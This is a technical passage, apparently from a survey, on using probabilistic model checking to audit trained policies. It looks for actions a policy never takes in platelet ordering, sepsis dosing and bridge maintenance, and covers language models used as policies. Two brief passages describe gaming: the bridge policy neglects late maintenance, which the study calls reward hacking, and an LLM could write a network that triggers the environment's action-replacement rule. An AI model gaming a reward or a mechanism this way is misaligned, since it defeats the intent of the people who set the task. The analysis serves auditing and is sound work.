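For all three queries, the chain for the actual distribution has as many states as the full MDP. This is expected, because a softmax policy never rules out an enabled action. A search for unused actions will therefore find almost none. The only unused actions are those that no reachable state of the MDP enables, and no policy could take them. For a sampled policy, it is more useful to measure how rare each action is.

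### A bound for rare actions

Suppose the policy picks action a with probability at most ε in every reachable state. The probability that it picks a at one particular step is an average over the states it might be in at that step:

P(a at step t) = Σₛ P(state s at step t) · π(a | s) ≤ ε · Σₛ P(state s at step t) = ε.

The inequality replaces every π(a | s) with its upper limit, and the final sum equals 1 because the policy must be in some state. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Over H steps, therefore,

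P(a within H steps) ≤ H · ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and H = 200, the bound is 0.0002, or one run in 5,000. For the platelet model, 200 steps is 100 days.

The bound weakens as the horizon grows. After a million steps it reaches 1 and is useless, and a controller that makes one decision per second takes that many steps in less than 12 days. Deploying many copies also matters. If 10,000 copies each run for 200 steps, the expected total number of uses could be as high as 2, even though each copy is very unlikely to take the action.

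The limit ε must hold in every reachable state, because an average could be small even if the policy picks the action half the time in one state. Under a softmax, the policy can usually reach every state that is reachable in the MDP, and there may be too many to list. If the chain does fit in memory, Storm can compute the exact probability that the policy takes the action within H steps. This is often far below the bound H · ε, because the policy may rarely visit the states where the action is most likely. The bound is more useful when the limit on π(a | s) comes from another source, such as a proof about the network that covers a whole range of inputs.

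The network's raw scores give an easy way to find ε. A softmax turns a score z(a) into the probability

π(a | s) = e^z(a) / Σ_b e^z(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The sum is at least as large as its biggest term, so an action whose score is g below the highest score has a probability of at most e^(−g). A gap of 13.8 in every reachable state is enough for ε = 10⁻⁶.

If an action's gap is large, rounding can make it look as if the policy never takes that action, even though its true probability is above zero. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a gap of around 104 rounds the probability to exactly zero. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of a little over 17 is enough. Gross and Spieker's construction includes only actions with a probability above zero, so it leaves the rounded action out of the chain. Exact arithmetic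 in the model checker cannot restore the action, so this error remains even with Storm's --exact flag, which the user guide suggests to anyone who doubts a floating-point answer.

The deployed system never takes the action if it samples from the same rounded probabilities, but it can if it runs at higher precision or divides the scores by a larger "temperature" to make the policy more random.

### Language models as policies

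The algorithm needs only an answer for each state, so the policy doesn't have to be a conventional network. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used language models instead. One function turns the state into a written prompt that describes the task and asks for a single action. A second function, the parser, looks for an action in the model's reply and can fall back on a default if it finds none. In symbols,

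π(s) = parse(model(prompt(s))).

The prompt covers only the current state, so the policy has no memory. Language models normally sample their words at random, and the software that ran the models didn't give access to the probabilities. The experiments therefore used fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. The results hold for those seeds, and with a different seed a model might pick an action that appears nowhere in the chain.

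One study tested five open language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on three small tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice from position 0 to position 15 without falling into one of four holes. The agent moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Four of the language models had a probability of between 0.96 and 0.98 of falling in, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel, whereas the trained policy never did.

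The fifth model on Frozen Lake, Mistral 7B, had a probability of exactly 0 of falling into the water, but it also never reaches the goal, because its chain has only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven positions. We can work out from the published figures which actions it uses. To visit only four positions and never fall in, the agent must choose "up" everywhere along the top row, where the edge of the grid blocks the move and the agent only slips left and right. Any other choice either risks a hole or leads down the left-hand side, where staying safe takes at least six positions. Choosing "up" in all four positions gives ten transitions, the number Gross and colleagues report. This policy never uses "down", "left" or "right".

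The study doesn't draw this conclusion because it didn't look for unused actions. Its queries cover only falling into water, running out of fuel and going bankrupt. It also counts faulty replies, and found two in a six-state taxi chain built from DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. With so few states, the result of a search for unused actions would depend heavily on whether the labels recorded the model's replies or the parser's defaults.

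Network size hardly matters when a query takes a fraction of a second, but a query to a language model can take much longer. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, the smallest of the five, took 15,276 seconds to build a 17-state chain for Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. The reported reason is that it writes out its reasoning before answering. On the stock-trading task, it exceeded a five-hour limit.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps the randomness and builds a chain in which each state is a piece of text and each transition adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Including every possible token would make the chain enormous, so the tool includes only the most likely ones, up to a chosen number or total probability, and sends the remaining probability to a terminal state.

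Even if such a chain contains no text of a certain kind, the true probability of that text can be as high as the total probability sent to the terminal states. The suggested threshold for Google's Gemma model is 0.9. If the tool kept exactly 90% at each step, the texts in the chain would account for only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the probability after ten tokens, and a search that found nothing would leave the other 65% unchecked. The same applies to a randomised policy if an auditor drops its least likely actions to keep the chain small. The final bound has to include the dropped probability, or the chain will show that the policy never takes certain actions when nobody has checked them.

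### Policies written by language models

In the weight-writing study, language models write the weights of a small policy network, which then makes the decisions like any other policy network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each received the PRISM model, the property, a short description of the task and the shape of the network, and returned every weight as a number. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Writing weights directly is feasible at this size because a few neurons can encode a rule such as "if fuel is at least 3 and a passenger is on board, pick this action".

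Gross ran each model three times on Frozen Lake, a taxi task and a stock-trading task. Before receiving any feedback, all 18 networks reached the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve. That probability is 0.822 for Frozen Lake and 1 for the other two tasks.

Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks picked an optimal action in only 39% of the model's states but completed both jobs every time. Their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result, including states the policy never reached. An auditor who tested these networks on states from the whole model could see them pick actions they never take in practice.

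A chain that ends at the goal can miss what a network does afterward, as the taxi networks also show. Gross checked the six networks written for two jobs on a version of the model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. All six had perfect scores on two jobs, and the original chains could not have separated them because those chains ended after the second job. They would also omit any action that a network first takes on the third job.

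Small edits to a network's weights can matter just as much. In another experiment, the policy had to keep at least four units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger, until both jobs were done. One DeepSeek network met this requirement with probability 1, although it picked optimal actions in only 37.9% of states. DeepSeek then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions, which raised that figure to 98.4% but cut the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1. A list of unused actions compiled before such an edit would likewise be unreliable afterwards.

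The prompts also included the rule that COOL-MC replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. A language model could therefore write a network that deliberately picks an unavailable action to trigger the replacement. None of the study's four research questions concerns unused actions, but an auditor searching for them would need labels for the executed actions as well as for the network's picks.

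## What exact analysis found in three trained policies

Three case studies from 2026 apply COOL-MC to policies with many more actions than the benchmark games offer. One is the platelet study. In the other two, Gross examines a policy that chooses drug doses for patients with sepsis and a policy that schedules repairs to three bridges. Each study analyses a single trained network, so a second training run on the same model could produce a different set of unused actions.

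| | Platelet ordering | Sepsis treatment | Bridge maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 31 order sizes | 25 dose combinations | 63 joint repair decisions |
| States in the full model | 1,684,220 | 717 | 156,579 |
| States in the policy's chain | 5,209 | 717 | 27,856 |
| Transitions in the full model | 20,369,593 | 112,821 | 50,915,203 |
| Transitions in the policy's chain | 41,987 | 35,045 | 227,468 |
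| Actions reported as never chosen | seven order sizes | none named | "do nothing" on all three bridges |

The platelet policy reaches 0.3% of the states in its model, and the bridge policy reaches about 18% of the states in its own. The sepsis policy reaches every state in its model, so restricting the model to the actions that policy takes removes only transitions.

### Platelet orders

The model represents a regional blood bank in the north-east Netherlands. One unit in the model is four pools of platelets. Demand averages 36 units (about 144 pools) a week, and the largest order is 30 units (120 pools). Average daily demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The bank issues its oldest platelets first and throws away any that expire. Weekday orders arrive the next morning. The bank cannot order at weekends, so the stock on Saturday morning has to last until Tuesday.

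Gross trained the network for 25,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, or 100 days. A missing unit was penalized five times as heavily as an expired one. In the finished chain, the stock has a 2.9% probability of becoming empty within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of becoming full.

The percentage for empty stock can leave out shortages, because the model subtracts a day's demand and adds the overnight delivery in the same step. Suppose the bank opens on Wednesday with 8 units, orders 10, and then faces a demand for 12. Four units of demand go unmet, but the bank opens on Thursday with 10 units, so no state counts as empty. The stock can only be empty on the morning after a day without an order, which usually means a Sunday or Monday. The 2.9% is therefore the probability of opening with no stock at least once in 100 days, and patients may go short more often than that. The percentage for full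 stock can also leave out waste, because platelets can expire at any stock level, while a full stock requires an order that brings the total to exactly 30, followed by a day with no demand.

To find out which orders the policy uses, Gross computed the expected number of steps before each order size first appears. Most sizes appear early. Seven have an infinite expected time, and the study reports that the policy never chooses them. A few others take very long to appear. The 19-unit order, for example, has an expected time of about 4 × 10⁸ steps, or roughly 550,000 years at two steps per modelled day.

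The policy is therefore certain to order 19 units if the model runs unchanged for long enough. If the chance is spread evenly over time, it is about one in two million for any particular 100 days. The 25,000 training episodes together contain at most 5 million steps, one eightieth of the expected wait.

The figure of 550,000 years depends on the most extreme demand in the model, which is also its least realistic part. The model caps daily demand at 20 units. Without the cap, a Poisson distribution with Wednesday's average of 8 would exceed 20 about once in 200 years. The model therefore excludes days that should occur thousands of times before the policy first orders 19 units. Gross acknowledges that the cap slightly distorts the tail of the distribution. The distortion hardly affects a probability of 2.9%, but it could greatly change the wait for a very rare order. Without the cap, the policy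 might also reach stock levels that it cannot reach now, and place some of the "never chosen" orders there.

The study reports seven unused order sizes in its results section but six in its discussion section, and does not explain the difference. The policy therefore uses either 24 or 25 of the 31 sizes, and an auditor who cares about a particular size should query it directly.

### Does "infinite" mean "never" for platelet orders?

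An action that the policy takes in only some runs can also have an infinite expected time. The rules of the platelet model make this almost impossible.

Stock on Saturday morning is at most 30 units, and demand can reach 20 units on any day, though this is unlikely at a weekend. If demand is 20 on both Saturday and Sunday, the bank starts Monday with no stock and nothing on order. This can happen under every policy and from every state, because no policy can order at weekends. A finite Markov chain that can always reach a particular state is certain to keep returning to it, so an endless run will include infinitely many Mondays that start this way.

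If the policy can place an order at some point after an empty Monday, each empty Monday gives that order another chance to occur, so it is certain to occur and its expected time is finite. An order with an infinite expected time can therefore never follow an empty Monday, but the policy might still place it before the first one. If the chain can return to its starting state, this is impossible, and "infinite" does mean "never". Otherwise, the yes-or-no query P<=0 [ F "pr30" ], repeated for each of the other order sizes in question, would show whether the policy ever places them.

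This argument holds only if the chain continues after a stockout. A chain built for the stockout query may stop there, as the previous section explained, but the 19-unit order shows that Gross did not use such a chain for the expected times. The probability of a stockout is 2.9% every 100 days, so a run reaches one after roughly ten years on average. If runs ended there, nearly all would end without a 19-unit order, and the expected time to that order would be infinite.

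### Labels on days when nobody can order

In the platelet chain, each ordering state leads to only one demand state, because the policy always places the same order in a given state. About half of the states are therefore demand states, in which no order is possible, and some of the ordering states fall on weekends. According to the study, each state's label is the action the trained policy selected, so the labels on demand states and weekend ordering states may be raw network outputs rather than real orders.

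This problem does not invalidate the list of unused orders if the platelet model follows the replacement rule that Gross describes in the bridge study. That rule replaces an unavailable choice with either pr0 (the zero-unit order) or dm (the demand step), never with an order of 1 to 30 units. So if the network never picks 25 units in any reachable state, the bank never orders 25 units.

The list of used orders is less certain. The network's only route to a 19-unit order might lead to a demand step or a Saturday, when the bank would never place the order despite its label. More than seven order sizes could then be unused. The share of states with a given label is also ambiguous. The 14-unit order labels 11.8% of the reachable states. If the labels record only real orders, the 14-unit order accounts for nearly a quarter of the ordering states, since the other half of the chain would be labeled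 dm. If they record the network's raw outputs, its share of real orders could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

The zero-unit order can be used to check the labels. The bank executes it every Saturday, whatever the network picks, so if the labels are correct, every run that starts on a Monday morning includes pr0 within ten steps. A longer expected time for pr0 would mean that the labels record something other than executed orders.

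The capacity rule also limits what can be inferred when the policy places no large order. The policy can order 30 units only on a weekday morning with empty shelves. The probability of empty shelves within 200 steps is 2.9%, so in at least 97.1% of runs of that length, the policy never has the chance to place that order.

### Sepsis doses

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can damage organs and kill. The ICU-Sepsis benchmark models its treatment as an MDP built from about 17,000 patient records. Each clinical state represents a cluster of patients with similar measurements, and two more states represent survival and death. Gross added an artificial start state, from which patients enter each clinical state as often as they did at admission in the data. The text gives 717 states in total, although the formal definition lists 718.

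In each state, the policy picks one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Level 0 means no dose, and level 4 is the highest dose range. Gross assumes that all 25 combinations are available in every state, so the model never replaces a choice and the labels match the treatments patients receive.

The network first learned to copy a policy that Storm had computed to have the highest possible probability of survival. Gross then trained it by reinforcement learning for another 25,000 episodes with a shield that replaced any suboptimal treatment with a randomly chosen optimal one. The finished policy has a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible. Gross describes the shield as part of training, and the chain-building algorithm queries the network without it, so the results describe the network's own choices. A hospital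 that kept the shield would have to audit a different policy, which would be stochastic if the shield still chose replacements at random.

The study reports how many states carry certain labels, and for two of the treatments it also gives the probability that a patient ever receives them.

| Treatment | Share of states | Approximate number of states | Probability of ever receiving it |
|---|---|---|---|
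| No fluids, no vasopressors | 32.4% | 232 | not given |
| Maximum fluids, no vasopressors | 20.4% | 146 | 0.5414 |
| Second-highest fluids, no vasopressors | 14.9% | 107 | not given |
| Maximum fluids, maximum vasopressors | 2.8% | 20 | 0.1029 |

The policy picks the most aggressive treatment in only about 20 of 717 states, yet about one modelled patient in ten receives it at some point. More than half receive maximum fluids without vasopressors, though the policy picks that treatment in only a fifth of the states. Patients pass through several states during their illness, so a treatment picked in few states can still affect many of them. For a rare and dangerous treatment, the probability that a patient ever receives it is much more useful than the number of states where the policy picks it.

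A third query gives a probability of 0.2159 that a patient survives without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors. It requires the "no treatment" label in every state before survival, including the artificial start state, where there is no patient to treat. Since the result is above zero, the network must have picked "no treatment" in the start state. Any other dose there would have made the result zero without changing any real patient's care. The start state would also distort a search for unused actions, because "no treatment" would count as used even if the network treated every real patient.

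The two final states could cause a similar error, because the algorithm labels every state it adds to the chain. A patient who has died receives no more fluids, but the network still outputs a treatment for the "died" state. That treatment cannot be the maximum of both drugs, because every patient who dies enters that state, and the probability of death is 0.1249, higher than the 0.1029 published for that treatment. It could still be maximum fluids without vasopressors. If so, the published figure of 0.5414 for maximum fluids without vasopressors includes some patients who never received that treatment while alive.

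The study does not name any unused treatment. The four published shares cover about 505 states and leave about 212 for the other 21 combinations, so the network might use all of those combinations or just a few. Gross could have found out by counting the labels, since the chain was already complete.

A treatment missing from every label in this chain would be a stronger finding than an unused platelet order. The policy reaches all 717 states, so there is no unvisited state where the network might still pick the missing treatment. The finding would hold for any mix of incoming patients that the model can represent. It might not hold for a patient whose measurements differ from the centres of the model's clusters, because COOL-MC gives the network only those centres as clinical inputs.

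Gross found that the network relies mostly on the fluid dose from the previous four hours. This was the most important of the 47 inputs in 93.4% of states, and removing it reduced the survival probability more than removing any other input. In the data, past doses correlate with the patient's condition. If doctors elsewhere dose differently, the network could choose a different mix of treatments for equally ill patients, and a list of its unused treatments might be wrong there. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and Gross repeats the benchmark creators' warning against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

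### Bridge repairs

The third model has three bridges, each with a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and all start in good condition or better. Every year the policy chooses one of four actions for each bridge: nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). The bridges share a budget of 10 that reloads every four years. Replacing all three at once would cost 12, which is always over budget, so only 63 of the 64 combinations of actions can ever be taken. A run ends after 20 years or as soon as a bridge fails. Gross invented most of the deterioration rates and warns readers not to rely on the absolute results.

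With the network trained for 10,000 episodes, the probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years is 3.55%. Each label lists the actions for the three bridges in order, so a1_1_2 means minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. This label is the most common, covering 33.6% of the 27,856 states. Major maintenance on all three bridges is second at 9.0%, and major maintenance on only the first two is third at 4.1%.

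No state carries the label a0_0_0, which means doing nothing on all three bridges. The absence of this label shows that the network never picks a0_0_0 in this chain. Gross built the chain to check whether a bridge fails, but it omits nothing relevant here, since a failure ends the run anyway. Gross concludes that the policy "always performs at least some maintenance action", which follows only if the environment also carries out what the network picks.

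It does not always have to, because the simulator replaces an unavailable pick with the alphabetically first available action. By the study's own naming scheme, that is a0_0_0, which costs nothing and is therefore always affordable. The label, on the other hand, records the network's pick. Suppose the network picked its favourite action three years in a row at the start of a run:

| Year | Budget available | Network's pick and label | Cost | Executed action | Budget left |
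|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | a1_1_2 | 4 | a1_1_2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | a1_1_2 | 4 | a1_1_2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | a1_1_2 | 4 | a0_0_0 | 2 |

In the third year, no work is done on any of the three bridges, but the state's label lists maintenance on all of them. The replacement rule would not change the list of unused platelet orders, but it undermines the bridge claim, because the replacement action for the bridges is the one the study reports as absent.

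The table shows what could happen, but the network receives the remaining budget as an input, so it may have learned to pick cheaper repairs when money runs low. However, the published reward does little to encourage this. Each year without a failure earns 1 minus the cost of the action divided by 12. If this is the cost of the executed action, picking an action that exceeds the budget costs nothing and has the same effect as picking a0_0_0. The network could then leave all three bridges alone without ever picking "do nothing". COOL-MC's documentation lists an optional penalty for choosing an unavailable action, which would discourage such picks, but the study's reward formula doesn't include it.

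Another result from the same study provides a stronger test. Gross computed a probability of 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ that the remaining budget ever falls to exactly zero. Because this probability is positive, the policy can reach a state with no money left. The study defines an action as available only if its cost is no more than the remaining budget, so the only action available in that state is a0_0_0. No state has that label, so the network must have picked an action it could not afford, and the simulator must have replaced it with doing nothing.

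There is one realistic way to resolve the contradiction. In the last year of each four-year cycle, the model reloads the budget before it subtracts the cost of that year's repairs. The definition of available actions makes no exception for this year, but the PRISM file might, in which case the policy could afford repairs even with an empty budget. A gradually shrinking budget is also most likely to be empty in this year. The other exception is a run that has already ended, in which no further action matters. If every state with an empty budget falls under one of these exceptions, there is no contradiction.

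The study doesn't settle what the environment executed. It describes the replacement rule, but its algorithm assumes that the network's choice is always available, and its background section says that all actions are available in all states. It does not report how many choices the simulator replaced. An auditor with the chain could find out by searching for unaffordable picks:

P=? [ F ("a1_1_2" & budget<4 & cycle_year<3 & year<20 & !"failed") ]

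cycle_year runs from 0 to 3, so cycle_year<3 excludes the reload year. The last two conditions exclude finished runs. If the result is above zero, some runs include a year in which the network picks a1_1_2 and nobody repairs anything. A result of zero would rule this out only for a1_1_2, so the auditor would have to repeat the query for the other labels, using the matching cost for each.

The replacement rule also weakens Gross's conclusion that the policy spends conservatively, which is based on the tiny probability of an empty budget. A policy that picked a1_1_2 every year would never empty its budget either. It would spend 4 twice, have 2 left, and have its further picks replaced until the reload. With a budget of 12, the same policy would certainly reach zero in its third year. The query detects whether a series of costs adds up to exactly the budget, which has little to do with how conservatively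 the policy spends.

Even if the simulator never replaced a choice, the finding would cover only one of the 63 combinations. The policy does leave individual bridges alone, since one of its labels is major maintenance on only the first two. The three most common labels account for 46.7% of the states, and the study doesn't list which other combinations the network picks and which it never picks.

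### Actions in other published chains

All three case studies have the same author and use the same tool, COOL-MC. Earlier work with COOL-MC mentions individual choices but doesn't list the actions a policy never takes. In the 2022 paper that introduced the tool, Gross and three co-authors trained a network on Frozen Lake. The trained policy chooses "left" in position 6, where it risks slipping into the water, and "down" in position 9. Both positions are reachable, so the policy uses at least two of its four actions. The chain has only 14 states, and labeling them would have shown immediately whether the policy also uses "up" and "right".

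Other groups also build Markov chains from trained policies, but a chain made for another purpose may contain no actions to search for. Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, studied a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. They had no formal model of its surroundings, so they ran the robot many times and assigned each moment a risk level based on the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. More than 3 metres counts as negligible risk, 2 to 3 metres as the next level, and so on up to a crash. They then counted how often the robot moved from each level to each other level and used the proportions as the chain's transition probabilities.

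Each state of the resulting chain combines a level of risk with whether the mission is still under way. An auditor can use the chain to find out, for example, how soon the robot gets back to a safe distance, but not whether it ever turns sharply at full speed, because the states don't record its actions. To check that, the auditor would first have to divide the policy's two continuous outputs, forward speed and turning speed, into ranges and label the sampled moments with them.

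Even with such labels, a missing action would mean less than it does in the platelet chain, because Dong and colleagues estimate their probabilities from observed runs. A zero means only that the robot did not make that move in those runs. In Gross's three case studies, a transition has probability zero because the written model excludes it.

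## Why an action is absent, and whether it matters

The platelet policy never orders seven of its 31 sizes, and the bridge policy never picks "do nothing" for all three bridges at once. A manager would want to know whether the policy ever had the chance to take these actions, why it didn't take them, and whether anything is lost without them, but the labels on the chain don't show any of this.

### Three causes and how to check them

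An action can be unused because no reachable state enables it, because the policy selects another action wherever it is enabled, or because the policy would select it only in states the policy never enters.

To check whether the policy ever has the opportunity, the auditor copies the action's guard into a label. For the 25-unit platelet order, the label would be

label "can25" = ph=0 & d<5 & tinv<=5;

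where ph=0 marks an ordering step, d<5 a weekday and tinv the total stock. If P<=0 [ F "can25" ] is true, the policy never has room for that order on a day when it could place one. For the platelet policy, the answer follows from the rules of the model. Every endless run eventually includes a Monday with empty shelves, and on that Monday all 31 sizes are enabled. Lack of opportunity therefore cannot explain any of the seven missing sizes. It cannot explain the missing "do nothing" label on the bridges either, because doing nothing is free and always affordable. Replacing all three bridges at once is different, because it is always over budget.

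If a reachable state does enable the action, the policy chose something else there, and the network's scores show how close the choice was. For each such state, the auditor subtracts the missing action's score from the chosen action's score, then looks for the smallest gap. If that gap is tiny, slightly different training could have led the policy to use the action. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes a related measure, state importance, which can be the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a state. State importance identifies states where the choice matters a lot, but it is the wrong measure here because a missing action could score just below the chosen one in a state where the lowest score is far behind both.

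The meaning of the scores depends on the training algorithm. In deep Q-learning, a score estimates the total reward the policy can expect after taking the action. In PPO, which trained the platelet and bridge policies, a score only determines how likely the network is to pick the action, so a low score is not an estimate of how bad the action would be.

The remaining check is to query the network on the states outside the chain, which number about 1.68 million for the platelet policy. If the network orders 25 units in any of them, that order is absent only while the blood bank's stock stays within its usual range. A manager who overrides the policy for a single day could push the stock outside that range.

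A policy can pass over an action in reachable states but pick it in unreachable ones, as it does with a1 in the toy MDP with the extra state 4. An auditor who compared only the scores in state 0 might conclude that the network would never pick a1.

### Why the network prefers other actions

In the bridge model, repairs reduce the reward for that year, while a failure ends the run and forfeits all later rewards. These rewards give a policy good reason to choose maintenance, but they don't explain why the network never picks "do nothing".

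Under the published reward formula, "do nothing" is the best choice in the second-to-last year of a run if all three bridges are in condition 2 or better. Without maintenance, a bridge loses at most one condition level per year, so none can fail before the last year begins. Doing nothing then earns the full reward of 1, and any repair earns less. A repair can't earn more in the last year either, because the reward is zero for any step that ends the run. The policy gets into this position regularly, since at least 88% of runs never have a bridge in condition 2 or worse, but the network still doesn't pick "do nothing". Either training failed to find the best choice, or the network gets the same result by picking repairs it cannot afford, which the simulator replaces with doing nothing.

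Limited exploration is a likely reason for training to miss a good action. The platelet policy made at most about 1.8 million weekday ordering decisions in training. That averages nearly 60,000 tries for each order size, but the tries are uneven because large orders are enabled only when stock is low and PPO samples from the network's own probabilities. If a good order size happens to do badly in its first few tries, the network picks it less often, so training produces less evidence that could correct the mistake.

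Training logs can help show whether an agent avoids an action because it led to bad results in training or because the agent rarely tried it. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains the choices of driving agents using the bad experiences logged during their training. To explain why an agent chose action A rather than B, the method searches for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralisation makes the agent give up A, and records whether it then chooses B. The search considers only certain groups, such as experiences from the same state or the same training episode, so it can miss a smaller one. For an unused action, even a simple count would help, since thousands of penalised uses would make the reward the likely cause, while only three would mean that the agent barely tried the action.

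An action may also be absent because it is redundant. If two actions have the same transition probabilities and the same reward in every state, using both earns no more reward than using one, and chance during training determines which one the network uses. No two platelet orders are exact duplicates, but ordering 24 units has much the same consequences as ordering 25, so the absence of one order size may matter little if the policy uses an adjacent size.

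Another approach is to change the environment and retrain the policy. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, give the example of a taxi that takes a detour when an observer expects it to drive straight to its passenger. They first let the taxi drive through walls and retrain it, but it still takes the detour. They then let it drive without fuel, and the retrained taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the fuel constraint explains the detour, which was a trip to the fuel station. Applied to a missing action, the method would show which rule of the environment makes the action unattractive. But it needs a new training run for every rule tested, and two runs can differ by chance, so an auditor would have to repeat the training with several random seeds before trusting the explanation.

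### Replacing one action with another

Whether an action matters is a separate question from why the policy does or doesn't use it. Wherever the network picks a given action, COOL-MC can substitute another, then rebuild the chain and recompute the same probabilities without changing the network.

Gross replaced every 14-unit platelet order, which the policy places in 11.8% of the reachable states, with a 6-unit order. The probability of a stockout within 200 steps fell from 0.029 to 0.0287, and the probability of a full inventory fell from 0.0105 to 0.0103. Gross concludes that the policy places 14-unit orders when it has enough stock to absorb a smaller delivery.

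That is possible, but there are other explanations. The network receives the stock level every morning, so after a small delivery it can order more the next day. The stockout measure is also nearly insensitive to this change, because the bank cannot count as empty on the morning when a 6-unit order arrives. The replacement can only affect the measure later, mostly by leaving too little stock for a weekend. A better test would use the expected shortage, which the model already calculates for each demand step as part of the penalty. If replacing the orders left the total expected shortage unchanged too, Gross's explanation would be much more convincing.

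In the bridge study, Gross replaced every minor repair with a major one, which changed 37 of the 63 joint actions. The probability that the budget ever runs out rose 19-fold, from 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.20 × 10⁻⁵, but that is still only about one run in 45,000. It is also unclear what the modified policy did. Its most common action, a1_1_2, became a2_2_2, which costs 6 instead of 4. Taking that action once leaves 4 in the budget, which is too little to take it again until the budget reloads. If the network kept picking it, the simulator would have replaced the major repairs with no repairs. The study doesn't report the probability of a bridge failure after this change, which would have revealed such a problem.

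If the network picks an action in no reachable state, replacing that action must leave the chain's states, transitions and probabilities unchanged. An auditor could therefore easily check the labels by replacing each of the seven unused platelet orders in turn. If any chain changed, the policy was using that order after all. The check covers only the network's picks, so it would not reveal that the simulator was carrying out "do nothing" in place of an unaffordable repair.

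The reverse inference fails, because replacing an action can leave every state and probability the same even when the policy sometimes takes that action. In the one-way chain from earlier, the policy takes action c in state s2 in one run out of ten, and c leads to s3. If another action also led from s2 to s3, replacing c with it would change only the action's label.

Gross makes this kind of inference about bridge replacement, the most expensive action. Substituting major maintenance for it everywhere left the probability of failure at 3.55%, so Gross concludes that full replacement is "entirely dispensable at no safety cost". But the probability would also stay the same if the policy never replaced a bridge. Counting the labels that include a replacement would show whether it ever does. Even if the policy does replace bridges to no benefit, a better policy might replace them at the right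 time, and the experiment doesn't test that.

Replacing an action in every state can also hide effects that cancel out, so replacing it in individual states is sometimes more informative. Gross and Spieker (2024) did this with a cleaning robot in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*. They found the states where the robot's action could lead directly to a safety violation, and replaced that action with either a suggestion from GPT-4 Turbo or the network's second-ranked action.

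| Violation | Original policy | Language model's suggestion | Network's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.660 |
| Charges wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changes rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idles wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The second choice made the robot more likely to run out of energy. A high score therefore does not guarantee that an alternative is safe. An auditor who wants to know what a missing action would do has to rebuild the chain with that action included.

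For a single use of the action, the auditor can often skip the rebuild. Let x(s′) be the probability of some outcome from state s′ under the original policy. If the policy is forced to take action a once in state s and then continues as usual, the probability becomes

Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

In the toy MDP, forcing a1 in state 0 gives a survival probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.32, compared with 0.86 under a0, so the network is right to avoid a1. The formula uses x for every state that a can lead to, so the auditor first has to add any of those states that are missing from the chain.

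### Changing what the network observes

COOL-MC can also alter the network's inputs instead of the actions. The network then receives a false state while the environment continues to run on the true one.

Gross used this to test whether the bridge policy neglects maintenance towards the end of the 20 years. Gross always gave the network a year from the last four-year budget cycle, so the input was 16 in years 0, 4, 8 and 12, then 17 in the year after each of those, and so on. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.07535. Gross calls this neglect a form of reward hacking, since the policy is not penalised for damage that would cause a failure after year 20.

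Unfamiliar input alone is not a good explanation for the year-16 result. The network may rarely have seen brand-new bridges that late in training episodes, which could make it perform badly. But Gross reports that fixing the year to any of the other budget cycles left the failure probability at the baseline, and those inputs were often just as odd. The result also fits the reward, which gives the policy little reason to maintain bridges in the last few years.

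The same method can show how precise an input the network needs. When Gross reduced the number of condition levels for bridge 1 from ten to three, the failure probability changed only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The network still responds more strongly to bridge 1's condition than to either other bridge's, so it does use this input, but it doesn't need the exact rating.

Searching the labels again after each change would help explain why an action is unused. If "do nothing" appeared as soon as the network was given a false year near the end, the true year would be what normally prevents the network from picking it. The study reports only the failure probability for this experiment. A new action in a remapped chain would not contradict the original finding, because it occurs only under false inputs, but it would show that a faulty sensor or a wrong date could cause the network to take that action.

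### Deleting the action from the full model

All of these experiments concern one network. To find out whether an action is needed at all, an auditor can delete it from the full MDP and compute the best outcome that any policy can still achieve. In the sepsis study, Gross mentions using model checking this way to test whether avoiding a treatment affects patients' outcomes. In a PRISM file, the auditor removes the action's commands and queries a minimum or maximum probability, such as Pmin=? [ F<=200 "empty" ].

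In the toy MDP, the best survival probability is 0.86 with or without a1, so a1 is dispensable. If we instead forbid a0 in state 0, the best survival probability drops to 0.32. Deleting a0 from the whole model would leave state 1 with no actions, and the modeller would have to decide what happens there. The bridge model has the same problem, because without "do nothing" a policy that runs out of money has no available action.

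The published optima show how much, or how little, a trained policy's unused actions reveal about this.

| Property | Trained policy | Best possible |
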